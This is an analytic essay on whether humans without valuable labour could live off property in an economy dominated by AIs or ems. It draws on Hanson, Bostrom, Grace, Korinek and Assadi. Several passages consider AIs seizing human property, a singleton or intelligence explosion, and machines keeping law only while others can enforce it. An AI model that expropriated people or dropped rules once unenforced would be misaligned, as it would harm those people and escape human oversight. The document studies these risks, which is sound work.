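# Would a More Productive Civilisation Leave Less Productive Agents Enough Property to Survive?

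## The question and the terms it needs

Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have argued about what would happen to ordinary people if machines did nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people can. People own land, houses and companies, which could support them after their labour has lost its value, provided that far more capable agents go on respecting their ownership. Part of the argument is about whether those agents would.

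Suppose a woman owns a house and some shares but has no skill that anyone would pay for. Software agents do the research, run the factories and trade mostly with each other. She can survive only if several conditions hold together for the rest of her life. The courts, or whatever settles disputes in that economy, must still recognise her as the owner of her property. Someone with enough force must defend the house if another agent tries to take it. The companies she holds shares in must pay dividends, and others must sell her food, power and medicine at prices those dividends cover.

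Anyone in her position is a less productive agent, meaning one whose labour earns less than its subsistence cost, the price of the food, energy, space and protection it needs to stay alive. Whether an agent is less productive therefore depends on prices as well as talent. A gardener who earns 4 units a day is less productive if staying alive costs 5 units a day, but not if it costs 3. A rentier is an owner who lives on income from property instead of wages. A less productive agent who wants to live without charity has to become a rentier, at least in part.

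In a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026), the host Daniel Filan described a world of this kind, set in about 2100, and his guest Guive Assadi confirmed that it was what he had in mind. In that world AIs do all the work, while people own land or companies, live off the proceeds and buy what the AIs make. Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thought people could own almost anything except the AIs themselves. He proposed that AIs with stable goals should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and hold property.

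### What she owns, and how much of it she needs

Philosophers and lawyers often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) lists four elements in an ordinary title to a thing: the liberty to use it, the right to exclusive possession (which puts everyone else under a duty to keep off), the power to let others in, and the power to transfer the whole title by gift, sale or will. Income comes from the power to let others in, since an owner can charge for it. The dividend is the equivalent for the woman's shares. A narrower usage counts only physical things as property. That would exclude her shares, so the debate needs the broader usage, which covers anything she can pass to another person.

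Some theorists reject the bundle and see ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing. The bundle is more useful here because a government can remove some of an owner's rights and leave the rest. It could let the woman keep her house but forbid her to rent it out, or let her keep her shares but tax away the dividends, and she would still be the legal owner but lose the income she lives on.

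An owner does not have to be strong to keep her property, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, workers occupy a steel factory to keep it running against its owner's wishes, and she calls the police, who evict them at public expense. What happens to the woman in that future economy therefore depends less on her own weakness than on who commands the police and why they would help her.

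Protection also comes in degrees. Suppose the woman's estate is worth 100 units in an economy worth one million, it pays her 5 units a year, and she needs 2 a year to stay alive. The economy then grows a thousandfold. To keep a constant share of all wealth, she would need 100,000 units. If she keeps only a fixed estate, she still has 100 units, but her share falls from one part in ten thousand to one part in ten million. To survive, she needs only 2 units a year, which she would have even if somebody took half the estate.

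The question is about bare survival. To survive, a less productive agent needs a survival-securing right, which is an enforced claim to bodily safety and to enough property, or income from property, to cover her subsistence cost, however small a share of total wealth that is. A fixed estate does not guarantee this. If her subsistence cost rises from 2 to 6 while her income stays at 5, she can keep all her property and still die.

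She could therefore lose out in two ways. One is expropriation, the taking of property without full compensation, which is total if the owner is left with nothing and partial if she keeps something. The other is that she keeps her property but can no longer live on it. The economist Robin Hanson (2016) pointed out in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that once robots do all the jobs, people will have to live on assets such as stock, patents and real estate, and that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. The institution of private property does not prevent this. Society undertakes to enforce each owner's right to exclude others, but if it wants to deal with the gap between rich and poor, it has to use separate policies such as taxes and welfare. Better courts would protect the woman from expropriation, but they would not help her if her dividends no longer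 bought food.

All of this concerns what would happen, which is a separate question from what anyone owes the woman. Readers have often confused the two. In a 2004 book, the bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's forecasts as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied in a 2006 mailing-list exchange with Hughes that he had mainly tried to predict what the technology would bring, and had said little about which policies to prefer. A reader may think that the woman deserves a large part of the new wealth, or none of it, and still want to know whether she would survive. The evidence for that kind of prediction comes from prices, incentives and how earlier societies behaved.

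### Copied minds, falling wages and a single ruler

Much of the literature imagines the productive agents as emulations, or ems, which older texts call uploads. An em is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a computer model that processes signals the same way, so that it talks and works much as the original person did. According to the publisher's description of *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), somebody could then train one em for a job and copy it a million times.

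Copying workers drastically lowers wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it will as long as its wages and any interest on savings cover some minimum standard. The copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware if wages are high enough to repay the loan. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so a few uploads who reason this way are enough to push the wage for contract law down to nearly the lowest that any one of them would accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their work, although the total number of lawyers has gone up.

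If the same thing happens across the economy, the result is a Malthusian state, in which population grows until typical income falls to subsistence cost. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) explained why people in rich countries have escaped it so far. Many couples want fewer children than they could support, human reproduction is slow, and children take about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Copies need no time to grow up, and Bostrom thought an upload population could double in days. He also thought a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

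In this Malthusian state, wages fall to what an em needs to survive, and Hanson told Hughes that staying alive would cost an upload far less than it costs a human. A wage that just keeps an em running would therefore not feed a biological person, so the woman with the house could not support herself by working if her dividends failed. A Malthusian state keeps wage earners near subsistence, but an owner of capital can live well above it, and Hanson expected most people to be much richer than the typical em.

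It also matters how many agents hold power. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom's examples in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) are a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton can control taxation and territory throughout its domain, so the woman's estate would depend on the aims of that one power. Most of the arguments for her survival are about a world without a singleton, where her estate would depend on what many owners expect from each other.

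Bostrom's 2004 paper also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompete", and much of the later discussion depends on the difference. He was worried about the fate of what he called eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who spend some of their time on love, art, games and talk for their own sake. Their competitors give all that up to work and multiply. Being outcompeted can mean that the eudaemonic agents gradually lose everything they own to these competitors, until they run out of resources and become extinct, as usually happens when one organism displaces another. It can also mean that they live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

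The woman could survive a falling share of resources, but not the loss of all of them. Bostrom doubted that the milder outcome would last. He questioned whether the eudaemonic agents could, in the long run, stop their competitors from engulfing them and taking their property. In a footnote he was a little more hopeful, suggesting that strict enforcement of property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents owned to begin with, a fixed estate, and confine the damage to other resources.

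He still thought the result would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. This judgement is about the whole future, so someone can accept it and still expect the woman to live to old age in her own house. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents also differ from her in that an upload with hobbies may be less efficient than its rivals and still earn enough to support itself.

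### The debate since 1994

Hanson's 1994 essay already contained most of these ideas. He advised readers to prepare for a large drop in wages by spreading their wealth over mutual funds, real estate and other assets, and he told those who did not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom described the same falling share of wealth ten years later, but Hanson was much calmer about it. Hanson answered the fear that uploads might seize everything by saying that short people do not kill all the tall people, partly because blond people might be next. The precedent effect is the rise in other owners' risk of losing their property after one group has lost its own.

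In 2009 Hanson turned from uploads to robots in general. He had come from a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the main point. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they know and like, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and safety for their lives and belongings. They would hardly choose by looking up how the inhabitants answer survey questions about their values. If they were choosing a country to retire in, demand for their skills would matter less, but the rest would matter just as much.

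Hanson argued that people living among vastly more capable robots would be in the retiree's position. They would have little to sell, so they would mostly need the robots to respect the law enough to leave their property alone. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people, human savings could buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world, however strange the robots' aims were.

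Katja Grace, who writes on the future of AI, agreed with him only in part. She wrote that sharing values does little good if it means that each party wants the same sort of thing for itself. But the people Hanson was criticising wanted a machine that has *your* good as its goal, and in principle that would be far better than trading with it. Dealing with the world economy is already pleasant enough, but it would be much more pleasant if the economy's main goal were to please you.

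Grace nevertheless favoured law, because it is much easier to check whether a machine has kept a simple rule than whether it is serving human values. Nobody can fully predict an agent more intelligent than themselves, so an outsider who sees a machine do something odd cannot tell whether it is serving human values cleverly or serving its own. She compared this with how people already treat large organisations. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers their toilet breaks, but has almost no hope of finding out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. She made an exception for an AI that improves so fast that it controls everything almost at once. In that case, she thought, people should work on its values, since the rest of humanity would have no say.

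Grace's argument is a good reason to prefer rules that people can check. It helps less with the woman's problem, because a machine can keep a rule for as long as others can enforce it, then drop it when they no longer can. Hanson came close to this difficulty when he conceded that the natives of a democracy might worry about newcomers who could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

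Hanson later made the conditions more explicit in *The Age of Em*. In a passage that his fellow economist Bryan Caplan quoted at length at Econlib (2016), he called it a reasonable hope that people would become the retirees of the em world. He suggested that ems might be reluctant to rob or kill people if both relied on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if ems kept many direct social ties to people. Caplan objected that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a small risk in each em generation would soon add up.

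The most recent full statement is Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited in January 2026 and which refers readers to Hanson's 2009 piece, *Prefer Law to Values*. Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that many parties settle on because each expects the others to, and he argues that AIs who depend on it would endanger themselves by robbing people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, but they expect AIs to go on wanting human labour. Assadi assumes neither this demand for labour nor the social ties that Hanson had counted on in 2016. In his version, people may live entirely off their property, with no AI needing or liking them, and their safety depends on what the productive owners have to fear from one another.

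## Whether an owner without wages can afford to live

Suppose for now that nobody steals, everyone keeps their contracts, and the courts uphold the woman's title to her house and shares. She can still die if her earnings and property together buy less than she needs to survive.

### Trade at a starvation wage

The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that she can still find a job. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as its advantage is larger for some goods than for others.

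Suppose a machine can make 100 loaves of bread or record 100 songs a day. The woman, after paying rent on her field and tools, can make 1 loaf or record 2 songs a day, and she needs 3 loaves a day to live. The machine gives up a whole loaf for every song it records, while she gives up half a loaf, so she does better to record songs and trade them for bread. At a price of 0.8 loaves per song, she gets 1.6 loaves for her two songs instead of the 1 loaf she could have made. The machine's owner gains too, because he gives her 1.6 loaves for songs that his machine could have recorded only by making 2 fewer loaves. The trade leaves both of them better off, but she still starves because she is 1.4 loaves a day short of what she needs.

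Bargaining harder would not earn her enough to live on, because the machine's owner will never pay more than one loaf for a song. At that price he might as well have the machine record it. She records two songs a day, so her wage cannot exceed 2 loaves. If the machine became ten times faster at both jobs, her maximum wage would still be 2 loaves. If it could bake 400 loaves a day but still record only 100 songs, it would bake 4 fewer loaves for each song it recorded, and her wage could rise to 8. She does well when machines improve much more at making what she eats than at making what she sells.

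In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked Korinek whether comparative advantage meant that machines could never replace human labour. Korinek replied that the theory shows that exchange can benefit both sides, but does not predict that its terms will be good enough for either side to live on. Wages need not fall below what a worker can live on. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation, and *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives conditions under which they grow without limit.

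Working horses fared badly when tractors replaced them, though they had not become any worse at pulling ploughs. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, records a fall of about 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and in a 1943 study, farmers in the South who used a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs saved up to half of their operating costs per acre.

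The spread of tractors lowered horse and feed prices, and Olmstead and Rhode think this helps explain why farmers kept both horses and tractors for several decades. But lower prices did not save the horses in the end. According to Csorba, slaughterhouses turned about 49 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1956 into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

Hanson used the same history in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, remarking that most horses "could not afford subsistence wages". Horses also had nothing else to live on. Around 1910, farm horses and mules grazed roughly 80 million acres of pasture, but they owned none of it, and as their numbers fell, farmers gave most of it to dairy cows and beef cattle. The woman, unlike a horse, can own property, so her survival depends on how much she owns and what it will buy.

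### How much capital she needs

Let *c* be her subsistence cost in the first year, *r* the yearly return on her wealth, and *g* the yearly growth of her subsistence cost, with both rates measured after general inflation. If she pays her bills at the end of each year and the rates never change, she can live on her wealth *W* indefinitely when

*W* ≥ *c* / (*r* − *g*).

The condition follows because her wealth must grow at least as fast as her costs, which rise at rate *g*. Each year she receives *rW* and spends *c*, so the remainder, *rW* − *c*, must be at least *gW*.

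If her annual costs *c* start at $20,000 and her rate of return *r* is 5 per cent, she needs $400,000 when her costs never rise, because the return exactly covers them. If they rise by 4 per cent a year, she needs $2 million. In the first year she earns $100,000, spends $20,000 and reinvests $80,000, which increases her capital by 4 per cent. If her costs rise by 5 per cent a year, no finite sum is enough, because she would have to reinvest the entire return and would have nothing left to spend.

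| Yearly growth of subsistence cost | Wealth needed to live on it indefinitely | Full years that $400,000 would last |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | no limit |
| 2% | about $667,000 | 31 |
| 3% | $1 million | 26 |
| 4% | $2 million | 23 |
| 5% | no finite sum | 21 |

Someone with $400,000 and twenty years to live is therefore at little risk even from the fastest of these increases. The condition matters more to owners who are young, who live for centuries because of medical advances, or who want to leave their heirs enough to live on. Constant rates are a simplification. Inflation and taxes, which have ruined rentiers before, would reduce *r*.

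Many people would not have the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

The kind of capital someone owns matters too. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, software becomes abundant and physical capital, such as computers and robots, becomes the bottleneck. Physical capital's share of income then rises towards 100 per cent, while AI software's share falls towards zero. If that is right, shares in a company that owned only software would be a poor source of income for someone without wages.

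### Why staying alive might become more expensive

Better machines ought to make most necessities cheaper, because factories and robots can build more factories and robots. Land, energy and some materials are exceptions, because their supply can't grow as fast as the population bidding for them.

Korinek and his fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz have modelled an economy in which machines replace workers. Output *Y* depends on capital *K* and on labour, which is simply the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *M*:

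*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Machines and people are perfect substitutes here, so an extra unit of machine labour lowers human wages. Apart from what the new machine produces, the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. Over time, investors respond by building more capital, and if it can grow in step with machine labour, wages return to their old level. Workers can then buy as much as before, even though their share of income shrinks towards zero.

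The outcome is worse if production needs something that nobody can reproduce, such as land. As labour and capital multiply, everyone bids for the same land, so human wages fall in real terms and landowners take all the rents. Even if production needed no land, people would still need somewhere to live. A worker whose wage buys as many manufactured goods as before is worse off if richer bidders drive up the price of housing. In this model, the woman has to pay more for any land she buys, but she gains from the land she owns.

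*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines as two populations that compete in the same way. Both supply labour and spend resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Production also uses a fixed factor such as land or energy. The amount of food and housing needed to raise a person has changed little with technology, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Machines can therefore keep multiplying at resource prices that people can no longer afford.

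People would benefit at first, because machines would mostly use things such as silicon, for which people have little other use. The trouble would begin when people and machines needed the same land and energy. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes the danger that superintelligent entities will take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. This need not mean mass starvation. Korinek thought the human population might decline because many people, seeing the price of space and education, would decide they could not afford enough children to replace themselves.

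Growiec and colleagues also expect scarcity to cause trouble. They describe a dual economy in which autonomous AI systems own part of the physical capital, respect human property and invest alongside people. The AI part grows so much faster that the human share of the economy gradually vanishes. They warn that two economies on one finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might respond by ignoring human property and setting human incomes at any level, possibly zero. In a footnote, they make an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space.

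Scarcity of land and energy might lead AIs to seize human property, but it would raise the woman's bills even if they took none of it. The paper's equations include neither land nor energy, so it is hard to tell from them how soon her bills would rise.

They do cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has historically been rather flat and may take a long time to rise much. But if output grows a thousandfold on the same land, and land keeps its share of income, the rent on each acre also grows a thousandfold. American farmers in the nineteenth century could meet rising demand partly by moving west and ploughing new land, which is not an option once all the land is in use. The woman's prospects would then depend on the return on her capital, which might also be very high in an economy growing that fast.

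### Comfortable heirs or poor rentiers

Hanson thought the return on savings would be high enough to live on. *Seek Peace, Not Values* considers the fear that other people's richer descendants might outbid one's own. Hanson granted that this could happen with scarce, widely wanted things such as houses with a sea view, especially when the bidders have similar tastes. If the richer descendants prefer mountains, their wealth raises coastal prices much less. But he did not think being outbid threatened anyone's survival. He wrote that interest rates had long been high and typical wages were far above subsistence, so modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive.

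A fund of $10,000 that earns 5 per cent a year grows to about $1.3 million in a century. If subsistence still costs $20,000 a year, the fund can then support three people indefinitely, or more than 430 if nothing is withdrawn for another century. But if the cost of subsistence rises by 4 per cent a year, it reaches about $1 million a year per person by the end of the first century. The fund is then little more than 1 per cent of what a single heir would need to cover those rising costs indefinitely.

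High interest rates in the past are evidence about *r*, but Hanson gave no estimate of *g*, the number that a large population of machines would be most likely to change. His point about tastes applies to more than sea views. Machines would not compete with people for bread, but they might well compete for the farmland and electricity needed to make it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was much bleaker. In a passage Katja Grace quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on the book, he suggested that most people might end up as "idle rentiers", scraping by on a little income from savings or the state. They might not be able to afford the anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that existed in their world.

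Grace agreed that this could happen but did not find it especially likely. She thought people would do quite well if they had some investments in capital, if others did not steal or manoeuvre away too much of their property, and if their population did not grow too much. She did not think the risks on these points were so large. But an owner can meet all three conditions and still run out of money if the cost of necessities rises nearly as fast as the return on their investments. Bostrom's rentiers could be in that position, barely able to live on their property even though they have lost none of it.

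### Owning the field instead of buying the bread

An owner can escape this race between returns and prices by owning what she needs instead of buying it. Suppose the woman spends $12,000 of her yearly $20,000 on food, housing and power, and $8,000 on everything else. If food, housing and power rise in price by 5 per cent a year, no fund that earns 5 per cent can pay for them indefinitely. But if she owns a field, a house and solar panels that supply them directly, she doesn't have to buy them. She needs money only for the other $8,000, which should include repairs to the panels. If that cost stays flat, a fund of $160,000 earning 5 per cent covers it.

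Renting out land could protect her almost as well. A plot that brings in $20,000 this year covers her subsistence cost this year, and if rents and subsistence costs rise together, it will still cover it in fifty years. But if she has to buy the plot, she will need $2 million, the same sum she would have needed in shares, because investors who want a 5 per cent return and expect the rent to grow by 4 per cent a year would pay that much for it. The protection is cheap only for people who own land before investors foresee the rise in rents.

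The price of land also gives some reason to doubt the worst case. If investors expected rents to grow as fast as their returns forever, land would be worth more to them than any finite price. As long as land has a finite price, they must expect rents to grow more slowly than returns in the long run. It is therefore more plausible that costs would outpace returns unexpectedly or temporarily than that everybody would expect them to do so permanently. But even twenty years of this could be long enough to use up someone's savings.

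People who own land might also sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz expected them to be tempted, because people may be less patient than AIs, and because AIs might offer more for the land if they could earn more from it. A sale at a fair price does no harm if the seller invests the proceeds in something that keeps up with her living costs, but she may spend them instead. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore considered forbidding people to transfer such holdings to AIs, so that people could go on using their own resources in a kind of reservation, whatever those resources cost outside it. Energy gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a supply of it. An income that rises with resource prices would also let people keep getting the resources they need.

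Such a ban removes the owner's power to sell, which is part of ordinary ownership, in order to preserve the owner's use of the thing. Growiec and colleagues suggest a similar rule in their survey of policies for universal basic capital, a scheme that would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital. They think individual holdings should not be transferable, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality.

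A land tax could bring the price risk back. Economists have long liked taxing land because its owner cannot move it abroad and its total supply hardly changes, and Growiec and colleagues discuss land and energy taxes to pay for transfers to people without wages. If the government taxed the woman's field at its market value, she would owe more money as land prices rose, even if she ate everything she grew. She would need an exemption, or a large enough share of the revenue to cover the tax.

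### How many people the estate must feed

So far the estate has had to support one person. If it must also support her descendants, and their number grows at a yearly rate *n*, the family's total subsistence cost grows at roughly *g* + *n*, and the condition becomes approximately

*W* ≥ *c* / (*r* − *g* − *n*).

With a return of 5 per cent and costs rising by 3 per cent, an owner needs $1 million if each generation leaves only one heir. If the number of heirs grows by 1 per cent a year, she needs about twice as much. Owning necessities directly does not solve this. A field that grows only enough food for one person cannot feed her four grandchildren, even if its market value has risen a hundredfold.

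Hanson did not expect most families to show restraint. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* quotes his calculation that if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Rich nations now have fewer children, but he pointed to groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons that grow much faster. Unless strong central controls stopped them, such groups would in time outgrow the economy, and most of our distant descendants would live near subsistence. The same physical limit means that no fund can compound at 5 per cent for a million years, so his modest savings could support many descendants for a few centuries, but not an unlimited number for ever.

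Even if most descendants were poor, some might not be. *Iterate the Game* predicts that "pockets" of people will always stay well above subsistence by choosing not to expand. One reader of Grace's post proposed a legal arrangement that might have this effect. It would treat a person and all of that person's copies as a single citizen with one guaranteed income, so anyone who multiplied would divide only their own share. Another reader replied that most of the population would then be copies of the citizens who multiplied most, so most individuals would still be poor.

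Bostrom could therefore be right about the majority and Grace about families that keep their numbers steady. Such a family might live comfortably off a fixed estate for a very long time. But its neighbours would be numerous, poor and far more productive, and the same reader pointed out that the family would have to defend its resources against them.

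## The argument that taking from unproductive owners endangers all owners

A family that lives off its land among poorer, more numerous and far more capable neighbours could hardly defend that land alone. Assadi argues that it might not need to, because the neighbours own things too and would endanger their own holdings if they seized the family's. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

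1. Many separate agents own property, and none of them can overpower all the others.
2. They rely on secure ownership when they work, invest and trade.
3. If some of them take everything from one group, every other owner has more reason to fear being next.
4. That fear costs the takers more than they gain.
5. Productive agents who look after their own interests will therefore let unproductive owners keep what they have.

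Assadi thinks this reasoning could restrain even a machine that wants only paperclips. The machine would prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but it could also take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. If it can't win a revolution alone, it may well expect to get more paperclips by working than by revolting, given the risk of losing.

### Only owners have something to lose

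The first premise requires AIs to own property. An AI with no right to own anything has nothing to lose from a precedent that weakens ownership. Assadi proposes rights for AIs that would give them a stake in the same legal system that protects people. He works at the AI company Mechanize, so he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing, although this proposal might slow it down.

Training an advanced AI is expensive, and an AI that keeps its wages does not pay that money back. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan asked why anyone would then build one. Assadi replied that a company could train AIs to willingly hand over most of their wages, or the law could give the company a partial share in each AI. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to give away its money could presumably train it to do whatever else people wanted, so nobody would need property rights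 for protection. Assadi agreed that property rights would be pointless if such control could last forever. But he expects the values of AIs to drift as new kinds replace old ones, and he wants property law in place when that happens.

The main argument has a problem if AIs give their wages away. An AI that hands nearly everything to its maker saves very little, so it has little to lose if other AIs start robbing people. Handing over only part of its wages avoids this problem, because the AI keeps the rest.

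The argument also requires many owners, because an AI that became a singleton would have nobody left to alarm. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster, at 5 to 10 per cent. He draws on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is more than one and dies out if it is less.

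Based on past data, Assadi thinks it about 50 per cent likely that the number for AI is above one. He puts the chance of an actual explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent, because earlier progress also relied on more chips and more data. In an explosion the stock of chips would be fixed, and the AIs would have to produce all their data themselves. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, so the 5 to 10 per cent is his personal judgement, not a result calculated from the model.

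### Ownership as a convention

In his interview with Filan, Assadi gave two reasons why property is useful. It saves people from going door to door every evening to find an unoccupied house. It also rewards effort. A restaurant owner who keeps the profit will clean the floors, but she might not if she thinks someone will take the restaurant tomorrow.

The example of the houses is a coordination problem, in which people mainly need to follow the same rule as everyone else. Suppose two AI owners, A and B, must each decide whose property claims to recognise and defend. Each can uphold everyone's claims, including those of people who no longer work, or only those of owners who still produce something. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and *x* is what each owner loses because the narrower rule might later be used against it.

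| | B upholds every title | B upholds only producers' titles |
|---|---|---|
| **A upholds every title** | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |
| **A upholds only producers' titles** | 4, 4 | 11 − *x*, 11 − *x* |

If they choose different rules, one defends the woman's house while the other tries to seize it, and the fight leaves both worse off. If they follow the same rule and *x* is below 7, neither can gain by switching alone. Either rule can therefore persist, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

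A focal point therefore matters, and existing law is an obvious candidate because everyone knows roughly what it says and public registers record who owns what. Assadi expects AIs to work alongside people for a long period, since they are already far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. By the time human labour is worthless, AIs would have traded under human property law for years and would expect each other to keep upholding it.

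Expectations of this kind protect people only if the AIs can't change rules together, or don't want to. If *x* is 3, the narrower rule gives each AI a payoff of 8, and they have no reason to change. If *x* is 0.2, the payoff is 10.8, and both would gain by switching together. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching. He considers three rival rules, which would reserve property for a single superintelligence, for agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or for AIs in general. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether AIs could adopt one of the last two without making their own property less secure.

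Assadi also argues that property does not depend on human instinct, which AIs might not share. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherer bands in which a hunter was virtually obliged to give his kill to the group. Bands punished stinginess with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. If humans lived like that for most of their history, ownership on the modern scale probably spread because it was useful in large economies, and AIs could find it useful too. But the same bands show that people can live for a very long time under a rule that gives the most productive members little protection. A group need not settle on private property, although no one has run a complex economy on such a sharing rule.

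### Why the other states leave Alaska alone

Assadi values all the non-federal property in Alaska at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and remove every right Alaskans have, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy.

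A rough calculation makes this plausible. $1 trillion divided among some 340 million other Americans is about $3,000 each. Someone who owns a $400,000 house would be foolish to accept $3,000 in return for an extra 1 per cent chance of losing it, because the expected loss is $4,000. But the 1 per cent is an assumption. If seizing Alaska raised her chance of losing the house by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be $400, and the risk to her house alone would not be enough to deter her.

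Filan doubted that the example carries over to people and AIs, for two reasons. First, Alaskans own plenty of guns and would fight back, so invaders would suffer losses even if they were certain to win. Second, other Americans resemble Alaskans. Filan said he could easily imagine being next, because he was more or less in an Alaskan's position himself. An AI that does all the valuable work might not see itself as similar to a person who does none.

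On the first point, Assadi answered that insurgents and terrorists have often inflicted heavy losses on much stronger opponents, and that people might destroy some things the AIs wanted before losing. Filan added that richer AIs would own more that people could destroy, but might also be far better at guarding it. Assadi did not claim a strong view on this. On the second point, he said the least capable AIs would also expect to become obsolete one day, so they would see the resemblance even if the most capable ones did not.

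Another difference is that Alaskans work. Filan came close to this point when he said that property rights are useful because economic agents need them to do useful things. If the other states robbed Alaskans, Alaskans would produce less, and the robbers would lose that output even if no other American felt any less secure. The 49 states therefore have several reasons to leave Alaska alone, and the example does not show whether the fear of being robbed next would be enough on its own. A better test would be a group that cannot fight, does not work and seems unlike everyone else.

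### What War Communism did to Russia

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy during the Russian Civil War, as evidence that insecure property is ruinous. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. In the interview with Filan, Assadi gave figures for the collapse that followed and called it perhaps the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history.

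The best check on his figures is *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011), which reconstructs Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. It combines output from farming, industry, building, transport and services, valued at 1913 prices and for the same territory. *Flight from the cities* (Smith, 2020) reproduces population counts by the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who put Moscow at 2,017,000 people in February 1917 and 1,028,000 in August 1920. Petrograd, now St Petersburg, shrank from 2,420,000 before the revolution to 740,000 in 1920.

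| | Fall according to Assadi | Fall according to the historical estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 80% | 84% for large-scale industry from 1913 to 1921 (78% from 1917); 74% for all industry from 1913 |
| Urban wages | about two-thirds | 96% for money wages after inflation, leaving out pay in kind |
| Grain harvest | 40% | 62% from 1913 to 1920 and 69% to 1921; a later Soviet series gives 41% and 53% |
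| Moscow and Petrograd, combined population | almost 60% | 60% from 1917 to 1920 |

Assadi's figures are fairly accurate, though he may have understated the loss of grain. Peasants hid part of their crops from the requisitioning brigades, so every harvest figure for these years includes a guess about how much they hid. In their data appendix, Markevich and Harrison reject the larger corrections that Soviet officials made from the late 1920s, when the government was blaming food shortages on peasant hoarding. Starting from 1913 exaggerates the fall a little, because that year's grain harvest was unusually good. Employers often paid wages in food and goods once money had lost its value, so total pay fell by less than 96 per cent, possibly by two-thirds.

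Markevich and Harrison do not separate the loss caused by the seizures from the loss caused by the civil war and the blockade, but their yearly figures narrow the possibilities. Total national income fell by 62 per cent between 1913 and 1921. About 29 per cent of that fall had happened by 1917, during the world war and the year of revolution, so War Communism cannot have caused it. A further 52 per cent of the fall came in 1918, and the remaining 19 per cent came over the next three years.

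The timing suggests that the fighting was not the main cause. Harrison, summarising the research, notes that fighting was widespread only in 1919, a year after the steepest fall. The Bolsheviks also intensified their policies as the war was ending in 1920, and famine followed in 1921. The decline was concentrated in the industries the state had nationalised. For these reasons, he and Markevich believe that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than combat.

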